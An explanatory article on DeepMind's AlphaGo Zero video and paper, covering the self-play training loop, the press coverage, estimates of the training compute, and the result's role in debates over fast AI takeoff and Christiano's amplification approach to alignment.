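# DeepMind's 2017 video "AlphaGo Zero: Starting from scratch"

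## The video and its release in October 2017

"AlphaGo Zero: Starting from scratch" is a short video released in October 2017 by DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. In it, David Silver, the lead researcher on the company's Go project, explains AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. The video accompanied a paper published in *Nature* on 18 October. The paper reported that after three days of training, the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

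People soon used that result in arguments about much larger questions, such as how fast an AI system might improve and whether one learning method could master many unrelated tasks. Most cited the paper or the result alone, not the video, which had a modest audience. In late 2025, Let's Play Index, a third-party catalogue of YouTube videos, listed about 228,000 views for it, compared with about 34 million for the documentary "AlphaGo - The Movie". The video is of interest because it shows how the project's leader chose to present the result to laypeople.

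### Go and the programs before AlphaGo Zero

The rules of Go are simple. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to control more territory and removes any opposing stones they surround. The game is hard for computers because there are so many possibilities. Black has 361 places for the first stone and White has 360 for the reply, as The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explained, and there are around 10^170 legal positions, compared with perhaps 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but computers took almost two more decades to beat the best Go players. Strong human players rely on judgement. They recognise shapes and threats on the board and have names for them, but nobody knew how to describe that judgement explicitly enough for a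 program to use.

DeepMind got around this by training a program to develop the judgement itself. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a description of the board and produces, for example, a probability for each possible next move. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to bring the output closer to a target. In supervised learning, people supply the target, which here is the move a strong human player made in that position. Reinforcement learning uses rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. The program acts, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In Go, the reward can be simply one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The program generates the games through self-play. It plays both sides, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, and it never runs out of games to learn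 from.

DeepMind's researchers trained the early AlphaGo programs in two stages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*. The program first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then played itself and learned from the results. The version now known as AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Wikipedia lists this as the first time a program beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo Lee won four games out of five against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. More than 200 million people watched, according to DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), and the win came about a decade earlier than people expected. AlphaGo Master then won 60 straight online games against top professionals in January 2017 and beat Ke Jie, the world's number one, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, that May.

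Andy Okun, president of the American Go Association, reported from Wuzhen on a talk in which Silver said that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were now the best data to learn from, and that Master's networks had trained on those games. But Master's training still began from human games, and its input included board features that DeepMind's engineers had written by hand.

Satinder Singh, a reinforcement learning specialist at the University of Michigan who reviewed the new paper for *Nature*, said the earlier work had left open the question of whether the program could do without people altogether. DeepMind's team had already explored something like AlphaGo Zero while building the first versions but could not get it to work, according to Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI*, a story that first ran in Quartz.

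### What Silver says

DeepMind also released another short video about the program, "AlphaGo Zero: Discovering new knowledge", which also features Silver. At least four news stories quoted him from a video or from "remarks on YouTube" without giving a title, so there is some doubt about which video each quotation comes from. The description of "Discovering new knowledge", which Lifeboat Foundation's *AlphaGo Zero* reposted, consists largely of sentences from DeepMind's blog post and does not explain how the two videos differ. Nature's news story, *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, embedded "Discovering new knowledge" beside a sentence about plays that no human had known.

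The quotations that best fit the title "Starting from scratch" are in *Google DeepMind's AI teaches itself to beat human players*, by the Australian broadcaster ABC News, which took them from "a company video". In them, Silver describes AlphaGo Zero as the final and strongest version of AlphaGo, and says it learned "completely from scratch, from first principles". Silver says the most important idea is that it learns tabula rasa (Latin for "blank slate"), meaning that it works the game out "only from self-play and without any human knowledge".

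A longer version of the same remark appears in WGBH's *Computer learns to play Go at superhuman levels without human knowledge* (2017), a story by the American radio network NPR. There Silver says the program did without human data, human examples, human features and human intervention. This list is more exact than the phrase "blank slate". It doesn't include the rules of Go, which AlphaGo Zero had from the start, or the learning procedure, which people had designed.

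Silver also contrasts AlphaGo Zero with the earlier programs, in a passage that the news agency AFP used. He says that all the earlier programs were told "in this position the human expert played this particular move", for one position after another (Le Roux, 2017, *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*). AlphaGo Zero was trained without this step.

NPR reported that a program starting from a blank slate matters outside Go because it can "learn for itself what knowledge is", and so could work in other fields. NPR credited this view to "the researchers", without tying it to either video. A program that depends on a library of expert games is limited to fields that have such a library. Without the library, the procedure needs only a set of rules and a way to keep score, so anyone who can write these down for another problem can try it there. Writing them down is most of the difficulty,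 since many important problems come with neither.

Silver also says that in a short time the program took in all the Go knowledge people had built up over thousands of years, and sometimes went beyond it. NPR quoted this remark, as did Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, which credited it to "a Youtube video". The remark sounds closer to the theme of "Discovering new knowledge", but neither outlet specifies which video it came from.

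Silver goes further in another sentence that NPR quoted, saying that the program rediscovered the patterns and openings humans tend to play and "ultimately discarded them in preference for its own variants". Go players put it more mildly. *Nature* printed a two-part commentary beside the paper, and Singh wrote the first part, *A big step for AI*. In the second, Okun and Andrew Jackson, also of the American Go Association, wrote that AlphaGo Zero's opening choices and endgame methods had converged on human ones, and that it "occasionally transcended" established sequences. Its middle game mystified them. Silver's "discarded" is therefore accurate for particular joseki, the set sequences of moves that players learn by heart, several of which the program replaced with its own, but not for human Go as a whole.

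### The blog post and the press briefing

DeepMind's blog post of 18 October now has the same title as the video. The company first published it as "Learning from scratch", and the old link in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost still has that wording. In the post, Silver and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, make the case more methodically than Silver does in his quoted remarks (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). They write that many successful AI systems are specialists that rely on enormous amounts of human expertise and data. For some problems, that knowledge is unreliable, unavailable or too expensive. Researchers have therefore long wanted algorithms that reach superhuman performance with no human input, and the post calls AlphaGo Zero "a significant step" towards them.

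Besides its point about the cost of human data, the post makes the bolder claim that the new technique is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Human data might be scarce and still be the best thing to learn from when it is available, but this claim implies that using such data holds a program back. Singh gave Quanta Magazine the usual argument for this, that a program that learns to imitate people can at best become a good imitator. That is true of pure imitation, but every version of AlphaGo also learned in other ways. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still won 60–0 against the best professionals. Starting from human knowledge did not prevent the program from surpassing people, so DeepMind could claim at most that a human starting point had made it weaker than it could have been.

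Silver gave reporters the strong version of the claim. "We've removed the constraints of human knowledge", he said, according to Sample (2017), in the Guardian story *'It's able to create knowledge itself'*, and the program can therefore create knowledge itself. Almost the same sentence appears in Nextgov's story and in Sulleyman (2017), *Google creates AI that can teach itself*, which got it from the technology site The Verge. The similar wording suggests that the quotes come from a single occasion, probably DeepMind's press briefing for the release.

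Silver and Hassabis are cautious in the blog post about applying the method to other fields. They write that if similar techniques work on "other structured problems", the breakthroughs could benefit society, and they give protein folding, reducing energy consumption and the search for new materials as examples. Hassabis was more optimistic at the briefing, where he called the method "good enough to make some real progress on some real problems". Nature's story explains the choice of protein folding, the problem of predicting what shape a chain of amino acids will take. Laboratory work on a single structure can take years, so there are few examples, and there are far too many possible shapes to check one by one. Like Go, the problem has well-known rules and a clear goal. Hassabis also told Quartz about a childhood dream of finding a room-temperature superconductor, a material that would carry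 electricity without loss and without extreme cold.

Silver also made some frank admissions at the same briefing, which were less widely reported. He said that programs trained purely by reinforcement learning often learn to beat their latest predecessor and forget how to beat older ones, and called AlphaGo Zero the project's first "really stable, solid version" of a system that learns from scratch. He acknowledged that the method would have to learn from much less data and experience to work on real-world tasks more generally. It would also need to work out the rules for itself. Hassabis was "pretty sure" that AlphaGo Zero could do this, given a lot more training time, but DeepMind had not shown it. Silver also told reporters that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". Nature's story puts this near Hassabis's estimate that the hardware cost US$25 million,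 which somewhat weakens Silver's claim.

### How the press carried it

Much of the coverage repeated DeepMind's framing, and some of it went further. Quanta Magazine wrote that the breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become". Some reports also made larger claims about protein folding. Nature reported that several DeepMind researchers had left AlphaGo to try "similar techniques" on practical problems, but Sample reported that AlphaGo Zero itself was already being used to study how proteins fold. ABC News reported that the team thought the program could help cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and cystic fibrosis.

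Smithsonian magazine wrongly reported that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 100 games to 0. That was the score against AlphaGo Lee; the score against Master was 89–11, as Sulleyman correctly reported. The blog post may have contributed to the error, since it gives the 100–0 score twice but states only that AlphaGo Zero outperformed Master. The 89–11 score is the better measure of the benefit of starting without human games, because Master shared AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, while AlphaGo Lee was an older program with a different design. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) said the program learned from "a million random moves". In fact, it played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and its moves were random only at the start.

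Most outlets also cited someone who urged caution. Sample pointed out that the method works only on problems that a computer can simulate perfectly, which rules out driving a car. He also reported Hassabis's view that AI able to match people across a huge range of tasks was still a long way off. Tim Salimans, a researcher at the rival laboratory OpenAI, told Quartz that the algorithm was about as general as the state of the art allowed, though "certainly not general enough to directly apply" to the problems on DeepMind's list. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, told AFP that the program was not programming itself, since humans had come up with the insights that improved it. Sandberg would start to worry when software came up with such insights itself.

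Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur at New York University, made the objection that most directly challenged Silver's message. He told NPR that the program had not mastered Go without human knowledge, because its designers had built much of what they knew about such games into the algorithm. He said that to show otherwise, they would have to get the same algorithm to build up knowledge from scratch on other kinds of problem. DeepMind replied in writing that the algorithm contained nothing specific to Go and that the company was already applying it to other sequential problems. It did not tell NPR how those attempts were going.

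## How AlphaGo Zero learned Go and what the tests showed

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a tree search that help improve each other. The network takes a board position and quickly estimates the best moves and the likely winner. The search uses those estimates to select which lines of play to examine, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's result, so the next search starts from better estimates. This description follows the *Nature* paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

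### The training loop

The network receives the board as 17 grids of 19 by 19. Eight show the current player's stones now and over the previous seven turns, eight show the opponent's, and one shows whether Black or White is to play. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids some repeats of them, and it needs the colour because White gets extra points, called komi, for moving second.

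The network has two outputs. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. Before training, the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves the program has already explored until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the result in the running average for every move along the path. AlphaGo Lee also used "rollouts", in which it played a position out to the end with quickly chosen moves to see who won, but AlphaGo Zero does not use them.

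At each branch, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√(ΣN)/(1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total of N over all the moves at that branch. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits in total. One move has P = 0.5, N = 60 and Q = 0.52. Its exploration bonus is 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.08, for a total of about 0.60. Another has P = 0.1, N = 5 and Q = 0.55. The network gave this move a low probability, but its bonus is 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.17, for a total of about 0.72. The program therefore explores the second move next. If the results are bad, its Q falls and the search goes back to the first. DeepMind did not publish its value of c. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*,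 Facebook's open reimplementation of the method, tried three values and got the best results with 1.5.

After the 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into P at the start of each search, so that the search may explore even moves to which the network gives a low probability. The game ends when both sides pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves. The result is recorded as z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

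Each position from the game is now a training example with its own π and z. The training program draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its training games. Its c is a separate constant, 0.0001.

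Every 1,000 batches, the latest network plays 400 games against the current best one and replaces it only if it wins more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. The winner then generates the next 25,000 games, and the cycle repeats. Some AI safety researchers later described this loop as amplification by the search followed by distillation through training.

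The only outside information in this loop is the rules, which determine who won each game. While the network is still random, the search gets almost no useful information except in the last few moves, where it can reach the end of the game and count the score. Tian and colleagues therefore expected the program to learn the endgame first, then the middle game, then the opening. In their own training run, the opening did lag, but the program learned the middle game and the endgame at almost the same rate.

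### The two training runs

DeepMind reported two training runs, which popular accounts often mix up. The first lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and, at the end of the run, beat it 100–0 under the same conditions as the Seoul match against Lee Sedol. The second run started again from random weights, with a network about twice as deep. It lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, and the resulting version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

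The three-day program was probably weaker than Master. The Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, citing a table of its self-play games, put its Elo rating at around 4,300 (Pascutto, 2017, *Zero performance*). Silver and colleagues rated the others in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Hardware while playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
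| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not stated | 3,055 |

GPUs are graphics chips, which also suit neural networks, and TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips that Google designed for neural networks. Zero's 327-point Elo lead over Master corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87%, close to the 89% it achieved in the longer match. The last row shows the fully trained network playing without search, slightly below the level of AlphaGo Fan. Search adds more than 2,100 points.

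Three hours into the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero chased captures, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups of stones could survive. By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several fights going on at once. In the corners, it favoured a weak move at 10 hours, and at 47 hours it most often played an invasion common among professionals. It later settled on a new variation of that invasion.

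AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. The outcome may depend on a single stone far away. Beginners learn ladders early because each move is forced, so they only have to follow the sequence to the end. Facebook AI (2019) noted that people routinely look 30 or more moves ahead in such cases.

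Tian and colleagues tested their own system on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its performance went up and down, and it still made mistakes late in the run. Raising the number of simulations from 1,600 to 6,400 helped but did not solve the problem. They suspect the cause is the type of network. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so they may be memorising particular ladders instead of learning the general idea.

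Facebook's run also casts some doubt on how smooth this kind of training is. Silver and colleagues reported steady progress, without the forgetting that had affected earlier self-play systems. Tian and colleagues saw large swings in strength. They also pointed out that a rating based on games between successive versions keeps rising as long as each version beats the last, even if it plays worse against older ones. DeepMind's run may really have been steadier, since its ratings also drew on games against other programs and its 55% test kept weaker networks from generating data.

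### Did human games hold the program back?

DeepMind tested the value of self-play by training a second network of the same design to predict moves from human games on KGS, an online Go server. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. It remained the better predictor of professional players' moves, guessing 54.3% of them against 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's main text has this second result the wrong way round. These figures come from its data table.)

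So AlphaGo Zero was not simply getting better at playing like a person. But the human-trained network in this test learned only by imitation, whereas every earlier AlphaGo had gone on to improve through self-play. The test therefore shows that self-play beats imitation, but it does not show whether starting from human games is a disadvantage.

The closest thing to a test of that is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and kind of network as Zero but began with human games. Master's rating was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, about 77% of Zero's 1,446-point lead. Most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee must therefore have come from things that Master and Zero had in common.

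Even the last 327 points may not all be due to dropping the human games. Master also used handcrafted board features and rollouts, and DeepMind did not publish its network size or how many games it trained on. A footnote in DeepMind's next paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, suggests that the two programs trained for roughly similar lengths of time. But to isolate the effect of the human games, DeepMind would have had to train one system twice, with and without them, and change nothing else.

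DeepMind also tested how much the network's design mattered by training four networks on the same two million self-play games and combining each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older kind of network with a residual network, a design DeepMind took from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Using one network for both p and v, where AlphaGo Lee had used two, added about another 600 points.

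In their blog post, Silver and Hassabis listed the single network among several differences that helped, but credited "the algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful. That is hard to accept given the two 600-point gains, unless "algorithmic" includes the design of the network. The gains are large next to AlphaGo Zero's total lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee, although they can't simply be subtracted from it, because all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already produced.

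### What the program had from the start

In the video, Silver says AlphaGo Zero learned without any human knowledge. The paper is more precise. Silver and colleagues list everything that someone would have to replace to apply the program to a different game:

- The rules. The program always knows which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and when the game is over, and its search relies on this at every step.
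- A scoring method, known as Tromp-Taylor, that gives a definite result even if the players stop before settling every boundary.
- The shape of the board. The network processes its input as a 19-by-19 image, so it has information about which points are neighbours.
- The symmetries of Go. A position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so each one yields eight training examples. The program also views the board from the current player's side, since the rules treat the two colours alike apart from komi.

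This is very little Go knowledge. Earlier programs had a rule against filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed spaces that keep a group alive, because doing so is nearly always a blunder. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the mistake. The symmetries were not essential either, since AlphaZero, the more general program in DeepMind's next paper, beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 without using them.

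The list leaves out human choices that aren't specific to Go. DeepMind's team also chose the type of network, the form of the search and the amount of noise. They tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. So although each run learned its weights from scratch, its search settings depended on an earlier run. Silver's claim of no human intervention is true of each run once it had begun, while Gary Marcus's objection to "blank slate" concerns the design work that came before.

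### The computing behind the training

In the AFP story, Le Roux quoted Silver as saying that algorithms matter more than data or computation. Le Roux also reported that the program had four processing units, while its predecessor had 48.

Those four TPUs were in the machine that played the matches, but many readers thought they were the training hardware. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* reported that training involved four TPUs and quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called it remarkable that DeepMind could train the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs". Silver and colleagues report that 64 GPUs adjusted the network's weights, but they don't say how many machines played the millions of training games.

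The number of machines needed can be estimated from their other figures. If an average game lasts 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games take about 390 million seconds. Finishing them in three days, or 259,200 seconds, would take about 1,500 machines running non-stop. If each had four TPUs, like the machine that played the matches, that would be about 6,000 chips.

The estimate is rough. It would fall to about 1,100 machines if games averaged 150 moves because the losing side often resigned early, and it would fall further if each machine could play several games at once. But it leaves out the 400-game tests between networks, which would add about 6%.

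Other people got similar numbers. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211 moves per game and estimates 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs. At Google's rental prices at the time, repeating the three-day run would have cost about $3 million and the 40-day run about $35 million. Two days after the paper came out, Pascutto calculated that the 40-day run would take about 1,700 years on one high-end consumer graphics card. He also noticed that Hassabis's figure of $25 million for the hardware made no sense for four TPUs and would fit a much larger number.

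In December 2017, DeepMind disclosed that AlphaZero, a separate but closely related program, had used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games and four to play its matches. The 5,000 figure is close to the estimates for AlphaGo Zero, so it strongly supports them but does not confirm them.

This was an extraordinary amount of computing for 2017. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. No other model in its dataset reached that scale until 2020.

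### Open versions of the program

DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained network, so other programmers rebuilt the system from the paper. The shared effort Pascutto proposed in his October 2017 post became Leela Zero, for which volunteers donated time on their graphics cards (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent.

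Facebook's ELF OpenGo had far more hardware. Tian and colleagues trained it on 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, which produced about 20 million games, and judged it superhuman after nine days. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, who had no time limit. Nobody could repeat the prototype's exact training run because Facebook's engineers had changed its code partway through, but the final version was stronger and its training run was documented. This is good evidence that DeepMind's result did not depend on an unpublished trick, and it suggests that the original method needed computing on this scale.

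Two years after AlphaGo Zero, training a strong Go program took much less computing. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street built KataGo, which also learns only from self-play and overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu puts this at about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 used for ELF OpenGo. One improvement was searching deeply on only some moves and playing the others quickly, which yields more finished games for the same computing.

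KataGo supports Silver's remark better than AlphaGo Zero did. Wu changed the method and got a stronger program with a small fraction of the computing. Silver's own evidence was mostly about the hardware used in matches, where AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many chips. But Master also played on four TPUs, so that saving did not come from learning without human games. DeepMind never published how much computing AlphaGo Lee's training took, so outsiders cannot tell whether AlphaGo Zero's training took more or less.

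KataGo needed less computation to train partly because Wu put Go knowledge back in. He trained the network to predict the final score and which player would own each point, so that it could learn which part of the board had lost it a game. He also gave it some handcrafted inputs of the kind AlphaGo Zero had dropped, and found that they still helped it learn significantly faster.

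## The result in arguments over fast takeoff and recursive improvement

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began a long public debate about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that a single AI might one day improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". Hanson, an economist, also expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but he thought many companies would share the gains by copying and trading improvements. They disagreed most about what makes a mind capable, with Yudkowsky stressing architecture, the basic design that does the learning, and Hanson stressing content, the knowledge and skill that people have built up over centuries. AlphaGo Zero had a simple architecture and almost no human content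 beyond the rules of Go, so it was an obvious case to argue about. The arguments that followed concern the result in the *Nature* paper, not the video.

### Yudkowsky's case

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the result evidence for his side of the debate. He posted it on Facebook and then, on 21 October, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI.

Yudkowsky's main argument was against Hanson's view, as he understood it, that AI could not make rapid gains in many fields at once because each field has its own large body of human expertise to absorb. Go had such a body of expertise, and AlphaGo Zero played better without it. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought the result confirmed this.

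AlphaGo Zero showed that a good learning method didn't need human Go knowledge, but not that this knowledge was worthless. AlphaGo Master was first trained on human games and still achieved most of Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee, and Zero itself rediscovered many human sequences.

Yudkowsky also argued that one lab had pulled far ahead, which would be unlikely if Hanson were right. If adapting AI to a new field takes many special components, a lab has to buy them from other companies, which keeps everyone at roughly the same level. AlphaGo Zero needed few components. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's unusual skill at using published ideas, or both.

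DeepMind had a real lead, but within two years Facebook, Tencent and a group of volunteers had all built their own versions. Improvements spread between organisations, as Hanson expected, although they spread this quickly because DeepMind chose to publish. Yudkowsky began his post by noting that the program "uses 4 TPUs", but that was the hardware for playing matches. Training probably took thousands of chips. The difference matters to his argument because a small project could pull ahead much more easily if four chips were enough for training.

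Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Most of his argument in the original debate had been about self-improvement, but AlphaGo Zero's designers had improved and simplified the architecture. So, he wrote, "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he would not have predicted this, and that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

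Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system that a program can learn through self-play, but he noted that people had needed centuries to learn it. He suggested that Hanson could still argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. In that case, he wanted people to write this down as an assumption that the world's safety depended on, and to watch for evidence against it.

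On LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the situation "looks nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis". The copy on MIRI's website, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, omits that sentence and keeps only his milder description of the result as "an element of evidence", which is easier to defend.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on LessWrong the next day. He had always accepted that AI could make the whole economy grow faster and that it often makes rapid progress in narrow fields. But he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought that progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

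Hanson put AlphaGo Zero in a family of simple, general tools that computer scientists have been finding for decades. Sorting algorithms, for example, are superhuman at putting lists in order, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot for a single tool. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is managing the complications. In such systems, he argued, architecture matters much less than the mass of detail.

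Hanson thought the real disagreement was whether, once people have enough good tools, a few simple combinations of them will do almost every job in the economy. If so, the team that finds the last missing tool might foom. Hanson didn't believe this, but he agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong. He had never claimed that people had already found all the simple tools, so he learned little from the discovery of one more.

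This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AlphaGo Zero shows that foom is likely. Its weakness is that Hanson could give the same answer to almost any narrow success, and commenters pressed him on this. One pointed out that Go and chess programs used to need the complicated combinations he described, and that AlphaGo Zero improved by getting rid of them. Hanson replied that he was counting the difference between having N simple tools and N+1. He compared AlphaGo Zero to a big terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common. Every quiet day is slight evidence that they aren't, so the evidence may cancel out overall. Another commenter accepted that reasoning but argued that AlphaGo Zero was perhaps the third or fourth case in a pattern, because similar neural networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games.

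Hanson thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems with strong, broad abilities, starting with the human brain. A commenter who leaned towards his view said he would move towards Yudkowsky's if a scientific consensus formed that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems became more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. A commenter on the other side would count it against foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture, and performance hardly improved.

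Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed how efficiently the program learned. One anonymous commenter guessed that humans had played about five trillion games of Go in all, roughly a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Others objected that the number of games means little because strong players learn mainly by solving problems and analysing games. But by the anonymous commenter's figures, a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, and AlphaGo Zero needed over 100 times that many in its three-day run. The commenter said people should be "really worried" by a version that needed only 44,000.

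Peter McCluskey, another commenter, had moved towards Hanson's view for a reason unrelated to Go. Yudkowsky thought humans had outdone chimpanzees through better mental architecture. McCluskey cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most tests of the kind used to measure IQ, and do better only at learning from others. If learning from others is the main human advantage, accumulated culture explains more of human success than Yudkowsky allowed.

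### Self-play and recursive self-improvement

AlphaGo Zero improved itself in one sense, since training on its own games made its network better. But only the network's weights changed during a run. People had written the search formula, the training objective and the test for accepting a new network, and the program could not change them because it could output only move probabilities and a prediction of the winner.

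In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the process for making AI. It might, for example, invent a better training algorithm, and the next AI, trained with that algorithm, might find a further improvement sooner. In Go, people made these improvements, as when David Wu redesigned the training for KataGo. AlphaGo Zero would have had to come up with changes like Wu's by itself to count as recursively self-improving.

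DeepMind's work included a small element of recursive improvement, since DeepMind used the network from the three-day run to help tune the search settings for the 40-day run. But the tuning adjusted only a few numbers, and people chose which ones.

The two loops can also behave differently over time. Self-play usually levels off as a network approaches the best play that its fixed design can learn. Recursive self-improvement could speed up with every round, or it could stall if each new improvement is much harder to find than the last. AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise is therefore weak evidence about which would happen.

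A commenter on Hanson's reply asked how to distinguish updating a network's weights from updating its architecture. This is difficult for some systems, because a network's weights might come to encode a better way of learning. The distinction is clear for AlphaGo Zero, because its weights only evaluate Go positions. Yudkowsky also made this distinction when he used the program as evidence about architecture and speed, and said that the self-improvement part of his argument was still to come.

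### Christiano's model for building aligned AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, called AlphaGo Zero's training loop a "proof-of-concept" for a way of building aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want. His post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), is dated 19 October, the day after the paper came out.

An AI trained by reinforcement learning will pursue whatever its reward measures, which in Go is winning. For most things people care about, nobody knows how to write down a reward that a powerful AI couldn't satisfy in some harmful way. Christiano proposed starting from a weak system, A, that is at least close to aligned. The training process would then repeat two steps:

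- Amplification: call A many times to get a better decision than it could make in one go. A might split a hard question into easier ones, answer each, and combine the answers.
- Distillation: train A to give the better decision directly, without all the extra work.

In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network, and tree search amplifies it. Christiano hoped that if amplification keeps a system aligned while making it more capable, developers could repeat the process until the system was very powerful and still aligned. He did not think tree search would preserve alignment outside Go, because a search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world could find harmful ones. He thought that letting an aligned system "think longer" might preserve it.

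In a later discussion, a commenter objected that Christiano had dealt with only half of the loop, because training a network to copy the results of amplification may be unsafe even if amplification itself is safe. The network learns to match those results on its training examples, but it may do something else in situations the examples don't cover. A mild form of this has already appeared in Go, where Facebook's version of the program still misread ladders late in its training. Such a mistake only loses a game in Go, but it could do real damage if made by a system acting in the world.

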